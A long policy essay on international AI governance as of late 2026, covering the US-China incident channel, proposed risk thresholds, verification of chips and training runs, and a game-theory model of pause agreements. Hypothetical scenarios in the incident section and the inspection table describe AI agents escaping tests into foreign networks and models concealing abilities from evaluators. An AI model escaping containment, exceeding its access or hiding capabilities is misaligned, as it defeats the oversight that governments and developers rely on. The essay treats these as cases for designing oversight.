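The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, and the statement contained no thresholds. The United States did sign the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which was about spreading AI's benefits and access to it. Poorer countries have good reason to want that agenda, but the summits gained signatures partly by moving away from the work on risk thresholds begun in Seoul.

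The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, just after the scientific panel's preliminary report. All 193 member states could take part. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) contrasts this with the G7 meeting at Évian a few weeks earlier, where the chief executives of AI companies joined the leaders. Of these forums, only the Dialogue gives country C a seat by right, but it is for discussion and can't impose anything on A.

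The United States opposes stronger international oversight of AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (The Korea Times, 2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official had already said Washington would press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies.

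The day before Trump's speech, 22 countries took the opposite position, writing in a declaration led by Finland and Norway that AI must remain under human direction. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, noted a call to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", dpa-AFX reports. Such an institution is almost exactly what is missing, but so far it is only a proposal.

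### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments could achieve more than a declaration by all the others. According to Fudan University, their contacts on AI began when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held a first round of talks in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls those talks a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials.

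Trump and Xi revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks solely about AI since Trump returned to office, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. An analyst in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected the two sides to begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

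Xi then visited Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November. It also announces an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications.

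EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The choice of term could affect what the rules cover. Superintelligence in the usual sense doesn't exist yet, so a channel for "SI incidents", read literally, would cover nothing that has happened so far.

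The two sides also stressed different dangers. In China's account of the talks, reported in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed joint work against the misuse and abuse of AI. On 10 November Bessent was more specific, saying he expected the countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). EconoTimes points out that China's public summary didn't list those areas, so they are best treated as American hopes. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, observes that China hasn't published a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of the agenda for both countries.

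### What officials said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Most of what the public has since heard about AI at the meeting comes from interviews.

| Meeting | In writing | In officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | Both governments: a dialogue on AI, and a channel for incidents | Bessent, 10 November: exchanges on testing models before release |
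| Shenzhen, 19 November | Chinese account: closer coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control | Bessent, 20 November: humans involved in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" |

China's state news agency published the Chinese account, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) repeats it. It also mentions an action plan, but Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) specifies that the plan is for the relationship as a whole. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

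Bessent described the military agreement on television the next day, and VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. His wording also varied. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the second would let a thousand drones choose theirs once a general had approved the operation. Without a written text, we can't tell which version the leaders meant. In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi had affirmed in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

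Trump's remarks are even harder to interpret. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes this, he has a strong reason to keep the regulations light.

The meeting may also have been the exchange that the White House had promised by November, as The Korea Times expected in September. If so, AI shared about an hour with trade, Taiwan and Iran, based on the timing in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues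 that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps.

### Why the channel needs a definition

The U.S. and Chinese governments haven't published what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the lack of a definition for reportable incidents the day after the announcement, and there was still none in mid-November. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

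If engineers at a Chinese power company found an American AI agent in their network, it may have escaped from a test, or American intelligence may have sent it. A warning from American officials an hour earlier would make an accidental escape much easier to believe. But the officials would first have to decide whether the escape was serious enough to admit. They would also have reasons to keep quiet, since an alert would embarrass a leading company and might show a rival what its models can do.

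A definition takes some of that choice away. It also makes the absence of an alert more informative. At present, if Beijing receives no alert, it can't tell whether nothing happened, nobody in Washington knew, or somebody knew and thought it minor. If both sides had promised to report every unauthorised entry into the other's computers, and kept that promise, Beijing could rule out the last explanation.

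The definition can also be too broad. If OpenAI had sent all of its notices to more than 100 organisations through an emergency channel, officials might have stopped reading before they reached the one that mattered.

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, also didn't oblige either side to call. They took on a duty to use it eight years later, in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war.

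Public health uses a more flexible method. A country must notify the World Health Organization of a disease outbreak if it meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. An AI version might look like this, with an alert when any two criteria are met.

| Event | Could it do serious harm? | Was it unexpected? | Did it cross a border? | Could it look like an attack? | Alert? |
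|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a scandal about a foreign mayor | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| An agent reads statistics files on a foreign government's server | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent in a test shuts down a foreign power station | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model reaches a dangerous level that its developer was expecting | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The last row is a problem for using the channel to support a shared threshold. A sensible definition of an incident would exclude crossing a capability level, because that isn't an accident and nothing has gone wrong abroad yet. The two governments would have to list capability levels separately from incidents.

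An alert also depends on the developer telling its own government. American federal law doesn't generally require frontier AI developers to do this, and under California's law, incident reports go to a state office. OpenAI seems to have missed the Medicare breach for weeks, and even a perfect hotline couldn't have carried an alert before the company noticed.

### If a developer crossed the line tomorrow

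| Mechanism | Threshold | Must anyone tell another country? | Can it stop a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and International AI Safety Report | None | No | No |
| Network of AI institutes | None | No | No |
| Hiroshima Process and OECD reports | None | No, companies report voluntarily | No |
| Council of Europe convention | None | Its parties exchange information "as appropriate" | No, but its parties must consider bans |
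| Summits and UN Dialogue | Seoul planned some, and Paris adopted none | No | No |
| US-China channel | None published | Officials expect alerts, but neither side has published a duty | No |

None of these mechanisms would clearly oblige anyone to tell another country that a model had crossed a dangerous level, and none could make the developer stop. Outside these mechanisms, the customary duty to notify neighbours of a serious risk might apply, if it covers software at all. EU law can force a developer to report serious incidents and withhold a model, but its reach depends on a connection to the European market.

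Governments can sometimes stop a model without any international body. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration pressured Anthropic to disable access to two of its Claude models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. The case shows that a developer's home government can act quickly and that other countries have little say. Their citizens lost the service along with everyone else, and the same government could have left the models running.

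### Groundwork or a substitute?

Supporters of these bodies can argue that binding rules usually start this way. The 1985 treaty on the ozone layer committed countries to do research and exchange information, but didn't limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol could set binding limits just two years later because scientists and diplomats had already done much of the work. Similarly, the safety frameworks that companies volunteered in Seoul became part of California law and the EU's code of practice within about a year and a half.

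Critics can point to climate policy. Governments have had a scientific panel since 1988 and annual conferences since 1995, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions are still far above their 1990 level. A government can join a dialogue with little effort and claim to be acting. The thresholds promised in Seoul disappeared from the agenda once they became difficult. The United States is talking to China about guardrails while asking the G20 not to build anything that could enforce them on either country.

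The critics are more convincing about the summits, whose declarations have become broader without becoming more demanding, than about the technical work. Any future treaty will need comparable tests and a definition of an incident, and the network of institutes and the OECD have started on both. But legislators in Brussels and Sacramento, not an international body, turned the Seoul promises into legal duties. International groundwork has so far become binding only where a government already wanted to legislate, so it isn't yet binding in the country with the weakest rules.

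Trump and Xi have an early chance to show which view of their dialogue is right when the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They could agree on a one-page list of incidents that each side must report. This wouldn't need a new institution, so it would be compatible even with Washington's objections to oversight bodies.

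## Agreeing and enforcing a common threshold

Even a perfect system of alerts would leave each country free to decide how dangerous its models are allowed to be. A common threshold would limit that freedom, so the countries involved would have to agree on its level, the event that triggers action, how to check compliance, what happens after a breach, and who has to join.

### Whose limit applies?

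Suppose five countries negotiate a limit on the yearly chance that AI from any of them kills at least 1,000 people. Each has asked its public what the limit should be, and the answers (invented here) are 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million, 1 in 2 million and 1 in 10 million. The countries will divide the agreed limit into five equal shares.

Countries whose publics prefer different thresholds could adopt the strictest one or the median. They could also set a shared minimum standard and let any country be stricter. For example, the laxest country might agree to a maximum risk of 1 in 100,000, while the three strictest hold their own AI to a fifth of the risk their publics would accept.

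| Agreement | Yearly risk from all five | Publics whose limit is met |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest limit, everyone joins | 1 in 10 million | 5 |
| Median limit, everyone joins | 1 in 1 million | 3 |
| Shared minimum of 1 in 100,000, with stricter national rules | About 1 in 230,000 | 2 |
| Strictest limit, but the laxest country stays out | About 1 in 50,000 | 1 |

The strictest limit would be best if every country accepted it, but it requires the laxest country to be 1,000 times as careful as its own public wants. If that country refuses to join, the result is the worst in the table. If it signs a shared minimum instead, everyone faces about a fifth of that risk. The median limit would reduce the risk further, but the laxest country would probably want something in return, such as access to the others' medical models. The most realistic choice seems to be to start with a shared minimum and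 a timetable for tightening it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked this way, and its members tightened the first limits within three years.

People outside the five countries would bear the risk too. Suppose citizens' panels in four countries without frontier developers each choose 1 in 10 million, because they expect little benefit. Adding their answers would move the median from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million. The negotiators might object that these four countries give up nothing by being strict. Panels from places that badly need a medical model could instead choose a looser limit. Negotiating governments might accept a rule that they publish the limit with and without the outside panels' answers and explain any difference. Outsiders would still have no vote, but anyone could see when the governments had ignored their answers.

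### A ban or a meeting?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Less than a month before that deadline, governments have no such agreement. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised the call with 20 partners, according to the campaign's press release. Fast Company (2025) lists supporters in the AI industry, including the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba.

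The other appeal is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The first 22 signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so counts of "22 countries" are slightly too high.)

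A red line fixes in advance what happens when a model crosses it, so governments don't have to meet to decide, for example, whether a model may help build a biological weapon. But they must agree on the wording while the danger is still hypothetical, and each will look for a definition that exempts its own companies. A threshold that only requires governments to meet when a model crosses it is easier to accept because it commits them to nothing else. They can then consider what the model actually does, but by that point one of them has a valuable product to protect.

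Neither appeal sets a threshold that governments could enforce. The organisers of the red lines call left governments to choose the lines. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the September call doesn't specify the thresholds, create an agency or bind anyone, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The September call also has no deadline.

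The two triggers would work better together, with a meeting at a lower level of capability and a ban at a higher one. The distance between them should depend on how fast models improve. If scores on an agreed test of hacking ability rise by five points a month, the ban applies at 80%, and governments need four months to meet and decide, then the meeting has to be called at 60%. If scores rise twice as fast, it has to be called at 40%. Someone independent of the developer should run the test.

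France hosted a further attempt on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that six countries signed, along with ten AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. In the official text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But they set no shared risk limits, and CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

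### What inspectors can and can't see

A government will accept a common limit only if it can find out, perhaps through inspectors, whether others are keeping to it.

| Object of inspection | Method | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Count chips, compare them with makers' sales records, measure electricity use | Undeclared chips at small sites |
| Training runs | Read the logs and repeat random parts of the run to see whether they produce the same model | More efficient methods, and training done elsewhere |
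| Test results | Run the agreed tests on the model itself | Abilities that the model conceals or the tests miss, or a second model kept out of sight |

Hardware is the easiest of these. A hundred thousand advanced chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, use about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or an electricity company. Inspectors can also check declared chips quickly by sampling. If a country has secretly moved 5% of its declared chips, checking 60 serial numbers at random gives a 95% chance of noticing, but this method can't find chips that the country never declared.

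A thousand undeclared chips would fit in an ordinary building. They would need 25 years to do what 100,000 chips do in three months, so a small secret site poses little threat at first. But suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After four years, the same thousand chips could do the job in under four months. An inspection system that ignores small sites will therefore become less effective over time unless it lowers the minimum size of site it looks for.

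Inspectors who see everything they need will also see things that companies and armies want to keep secret, such as the code behind a new training method. A sealed computer at the site could do the checks instead and report only whether the training run matches the declaration. Both sides would have to trust that computer, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

### How long can a pause last?

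Inspectors also have to find cheating while there is still time to respond. In the economics paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) argues that this time shrinks during a pause even if nobody cheats. Gan intends the paper as a test for proposals like Plan A from the AI Futures Project. Under that plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

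The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. Picking up ideas provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but there are fewer left to pick up as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

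In the agreement, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. They also keep installing chips, and total computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits a year, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The gap between the declared models stays the same during the pause, so a government that watches only that gap would miss the growing danger.

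Gan then asks when cheating pays. The paper gives each country 3.2 for a secret advance that the other doesn't answer, 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both countries are in a race. With P as the probability of discovery in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × P + 3.2 × (1 − P)

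which requires P to be about 32% or more. If inspectors would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the country has a window of *w* months to respond, then P = 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, and the condition becomes

*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Monitoring can be both sufficient and worthwhile only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that in month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring.

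| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
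| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, and so worth more to both sides. In the half-price case, the agreement lasts until so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that cheating could no longer succeed in time. Agreement is hardest between equal rivals, because a follower with the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months, but halving the cost of monitoring would let even that agreement start.

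These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the model's figures for how much countries value survival and control, and the 12 months the follower has to respond to a cheating leader are also assumed. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and the cost of monitoring doesn't include the secrets it reveals. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in its simulation the leader would still finish first after restarting. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the dates, since it follows from more chips making a secret programme faster. Limiting new chips during the pause might therefore help, though the paper doesn't model this.

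A 32% chance of discovery deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but not one that is reckless or has misjudged the odds. A country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of going undetected. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% at the start would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the figure in the paper's main scenario is 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather tolerate cheating by the follower than join a race, so the threat isn't believable until about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. Under those assumptions, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A disaster could frighten governments into signing an agreement, but if it frightened them enough, it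 could also make them unwilling to enforce it.

Gan tests a rule that makes only the leader in an AI race keep its monthly risk below a ceiling. If the follower is ignored, the rule cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. When the follower is also racing, the rule raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because the ceiling slows the leader in the late, most dangerous stage and gives the unrestrained follower time to catch up. Other rules for the leader alone work much better. One that spreads the delay over the whole period and reserves a quarter of computing power for safety lowers the global chance to 41%. These probabilities come from an invented scenario, but they show that a sensible national limit can increase global risk when no other country has one.

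### When someone breaks the limit

The least drastic response is for the developer that crossed the threshold to pause while inspectors examine the model. The pause should start automatically, because governments that must first debate whether a breach occurred could easily lose two months. In Gan's example, each month that the leader needs to restart shortens the life of the agreement by about four months. A false alarm would delay a company by a few weeks, so the agreement could end the pause after a fixed time unless a majority of members vote to extend it.

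If the developer or its government refuses to pause, other countries can shut the company out of their markets. In *Statement* (September 2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm. Exclusion hurts a company that sells abroad, but it does little to a laboratory that a government funds for its own purposes, which is also the most likely place for a secret programme.

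Restricting chips affects both kinds of developer, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, is based in the Netherlands, whose government signed both the September call and the Paris declaration. But chip restrictions don't stop existing chips from working. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's ideas lengthens it to 14.9 months, so better protection against theft could achieve more than an export ban.

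As a last resort, the agreement could release its members from their own obligations if another member defects. International law already allows something like this after a serious breach of a treaty. Gan's model relies on this threat, and without it a country that complies falls behind one that cheats. But carrying out the threat endangers everyone. After accusing Russia of cheating, the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and neither country has been under its limits since. A more careful clause would release members step by step, for example by letting them resume training only up to the level the cheating country has reached.

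### Who has to join

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers and involve only two sets of inspectors. The two governments have begun to talk, but so far about incidents rather than limits. Gan's results are a reason to hurry, because the closer the rivals are, the less time each has to respond to a breach. They are also a reason to be cautious about how long a deal could last. In an example where two countries have equal capability and computing power, and a 12-month lead would be decisive, the agreement holds until month 12.4. A two-country deal would also leave nearly everyone who bears the risk without a say in the limit.

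Countries with large markets could act without either power. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year, $30 billion of it in a coalition's member countries, and meeting the coalition's threshold would cost it $10 billion. It should comply if it thinks the chance of being excluded for not complying is more than one in three. If it earns only $5 billion there, complying would cost more than exclusion. The signatories of the September call include Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia, so they could form a coalition with a market share closer to the first example, especially if the rest of the EU joined.

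The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, which gave them a reason to join. But giving up a foreign company's AI would be harder than giving up its refrigerants was, because refrigerants had other suppliers. The US government could also respond with tariffs. The coalition's conditions would have to cover models that companies use only internally.

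A universal body would have the best claim to speak for everyone. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced models. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian news report, lists their immediate demands: keeping models physically disconnected from outside networks during testing, having independent supervisors watch the tests, and keeping a register of serious cyber incidents that would eventually become public. These would be practical first steps for such a body because none requires countries to agree on an acceptable probability of disaster. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has been discussing a looser idea, an international council for technological stability.

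The scientists' proposal also drew objections. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, called the summer's incidents engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat. He may be right, but disconnecting a model during a test is a remedy for engineering failures too. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology at the European Commission, said the AI Act already provides enough protection. But the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed the call to explore an international institution a month earlier, and the Act can't protect people in countries where it doesn't apply.

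### Is nuclear inspection a good model?

People who want a universal body often have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an equivalent for superintelligence. The comparison works reasonably well for hardware because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive, come from few suppliers and can be counted. The agency also treats time much as Gan does. It aims to detect within a month the loss of eight kilograms of separated plutonium, which a country could quickly turn into a bomb.

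It works badly for the models themselves. A trained model fits on a few hard drives, gives off no radiation, and can be copied. An inspector who finds all of a country's plutonium in the right store knows that none is missing, but finding a model in the right data centre doesn't show that there are no copies elsewhere.

The politics are a bigger obstacle. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections are compulsory for countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only the inspections they choose. An AI agency would have to begin with the most advanced countries, where the danger is. When the IAEA finds a breach, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An exact copy of the nuclear system would therefore be weakest in the two countries that matter most. It also took 13 years from the IAEA's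 founding in 1957 for the treaty to come into force, while AI companies now release new models every few months.

The part of the nuclear bargain most worth copying is the promise of help with civilian nuclear technology for countries that gave up weapons. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), the Nobel laureates and nuclear experts who met in Rome in July propose something similar for AI, combining restraint in its most destabilising uses with ways to share its benefits. A country that gets cheap access to safe medical models in return for inspections stands to lose that access if it leaves the agreement.

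### Can the companies slow down together?

On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for restraint in building frontier AI. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports their warning that the field "could be close to automating AI research", after which capabilities might improve faster than people can understand or control. The signatories' inside knowledge makes their warning worth attention, although they also work for the companies that could slow down.

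In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic turned the idea into three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate the speed of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. A company can bring in evaluators on its own, but coordinating speed would require competitors to agree to hold back their products, and competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements.

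American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In an earlier case, the government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. AI companies that jointly postponed a model would say they were protecting the public, but companies might also say this if they wanted more time to profit from their old models.

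The companies have several lawful ways to slow down. Each can do what a rival has announced, as long as they haven't agreed on it. They can usually develop safety tests together, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals who can observe each other may slow down without any agreement if the danger is great enough. However, evaluators who passed one company's plans to another could create evidence of collusion, so they should report to a public authority instead.

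A law is the most reliable solution. If a regulator orders every developer to stop at the same capability threshold, they are obeying a rule, not making a private deal. Congress could also exempt a narrow kind of agreement from antitrust law, as it has done for companies that cooperate in national emergencies. The exemption should cover only thresholds that a public body has approved, apply equally to newcomers, and expire unless Congress renews it. Without those conditions, the largest developers could use safety agreements to protect their market position. American law can't solve the problem alone, since European and other authorities enforce their own competition rules.

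### The main objections

A binding limit would delay medicines and other benefits along with dangers, and poor countries might remain dependent on older systems. But a threshold for dangerous capabilities wouldn't have to affect models already in use, and a treaty could exempt specialised medical systems that can't do much else. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, which is very uncertain. In Gan's scenario, a two-year pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish development can then protect everyone. If it can't, the pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 79%.

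Sceptics also doubt that inspectors would find a secret programme. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and its full extent became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers to visit undeclared sites, and an AI agreement would need such powers from the start. It would also need to protect and reward whistleblowers, because a large training project involves hundreds of people, any of whom could report a breach. These measures would make cheating riskier but couldn't rule it out, so the common threshold should leave enough margin that one undetected breach isn't a disaster.

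The objection that enforcement could concentrate power is harder to answer. An institution that can enter any data centre and halt any training run would give great power to whoever controlled it. Governments could misuse inspections to spy on rivals or on their own citizens, and a limit that kept countries in their current positions in AI would benefit the United States and China most. Having one body inspect and another decide on penalties would reduce the danger, and neither would need to see what users type into a chatbot. But without an agreement, AI development could also concentrate power in a few companies or in the first government to reach superintelligence, with no negotiated limits on them.

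American opposition is the most immediate obstacle. The Trump administration was resisting international regulation when the red lines call appeared in 2025, and it still opposes global bodies. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions in November, according to Stanciuc, even though his government didn't sign. A reciprocal deal with China would need inspectors from the two countries but no new institution, so an administration that dislikes the UN could defend it as an arms-control agreement. Meanwhile, other governments could agree on the shared minimum among themselves and make market access depend on it. That would put pressure on American companies, but it couldn't bind the US government if it chose to back them. Plan A assumes that Washington and Beijing will reach their agreement in 2029, the year President Trump's term ends. If computing power keeps doubling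 every six months, as Gan assumes, they would start with at least 16 times as much of it to track as there is today.
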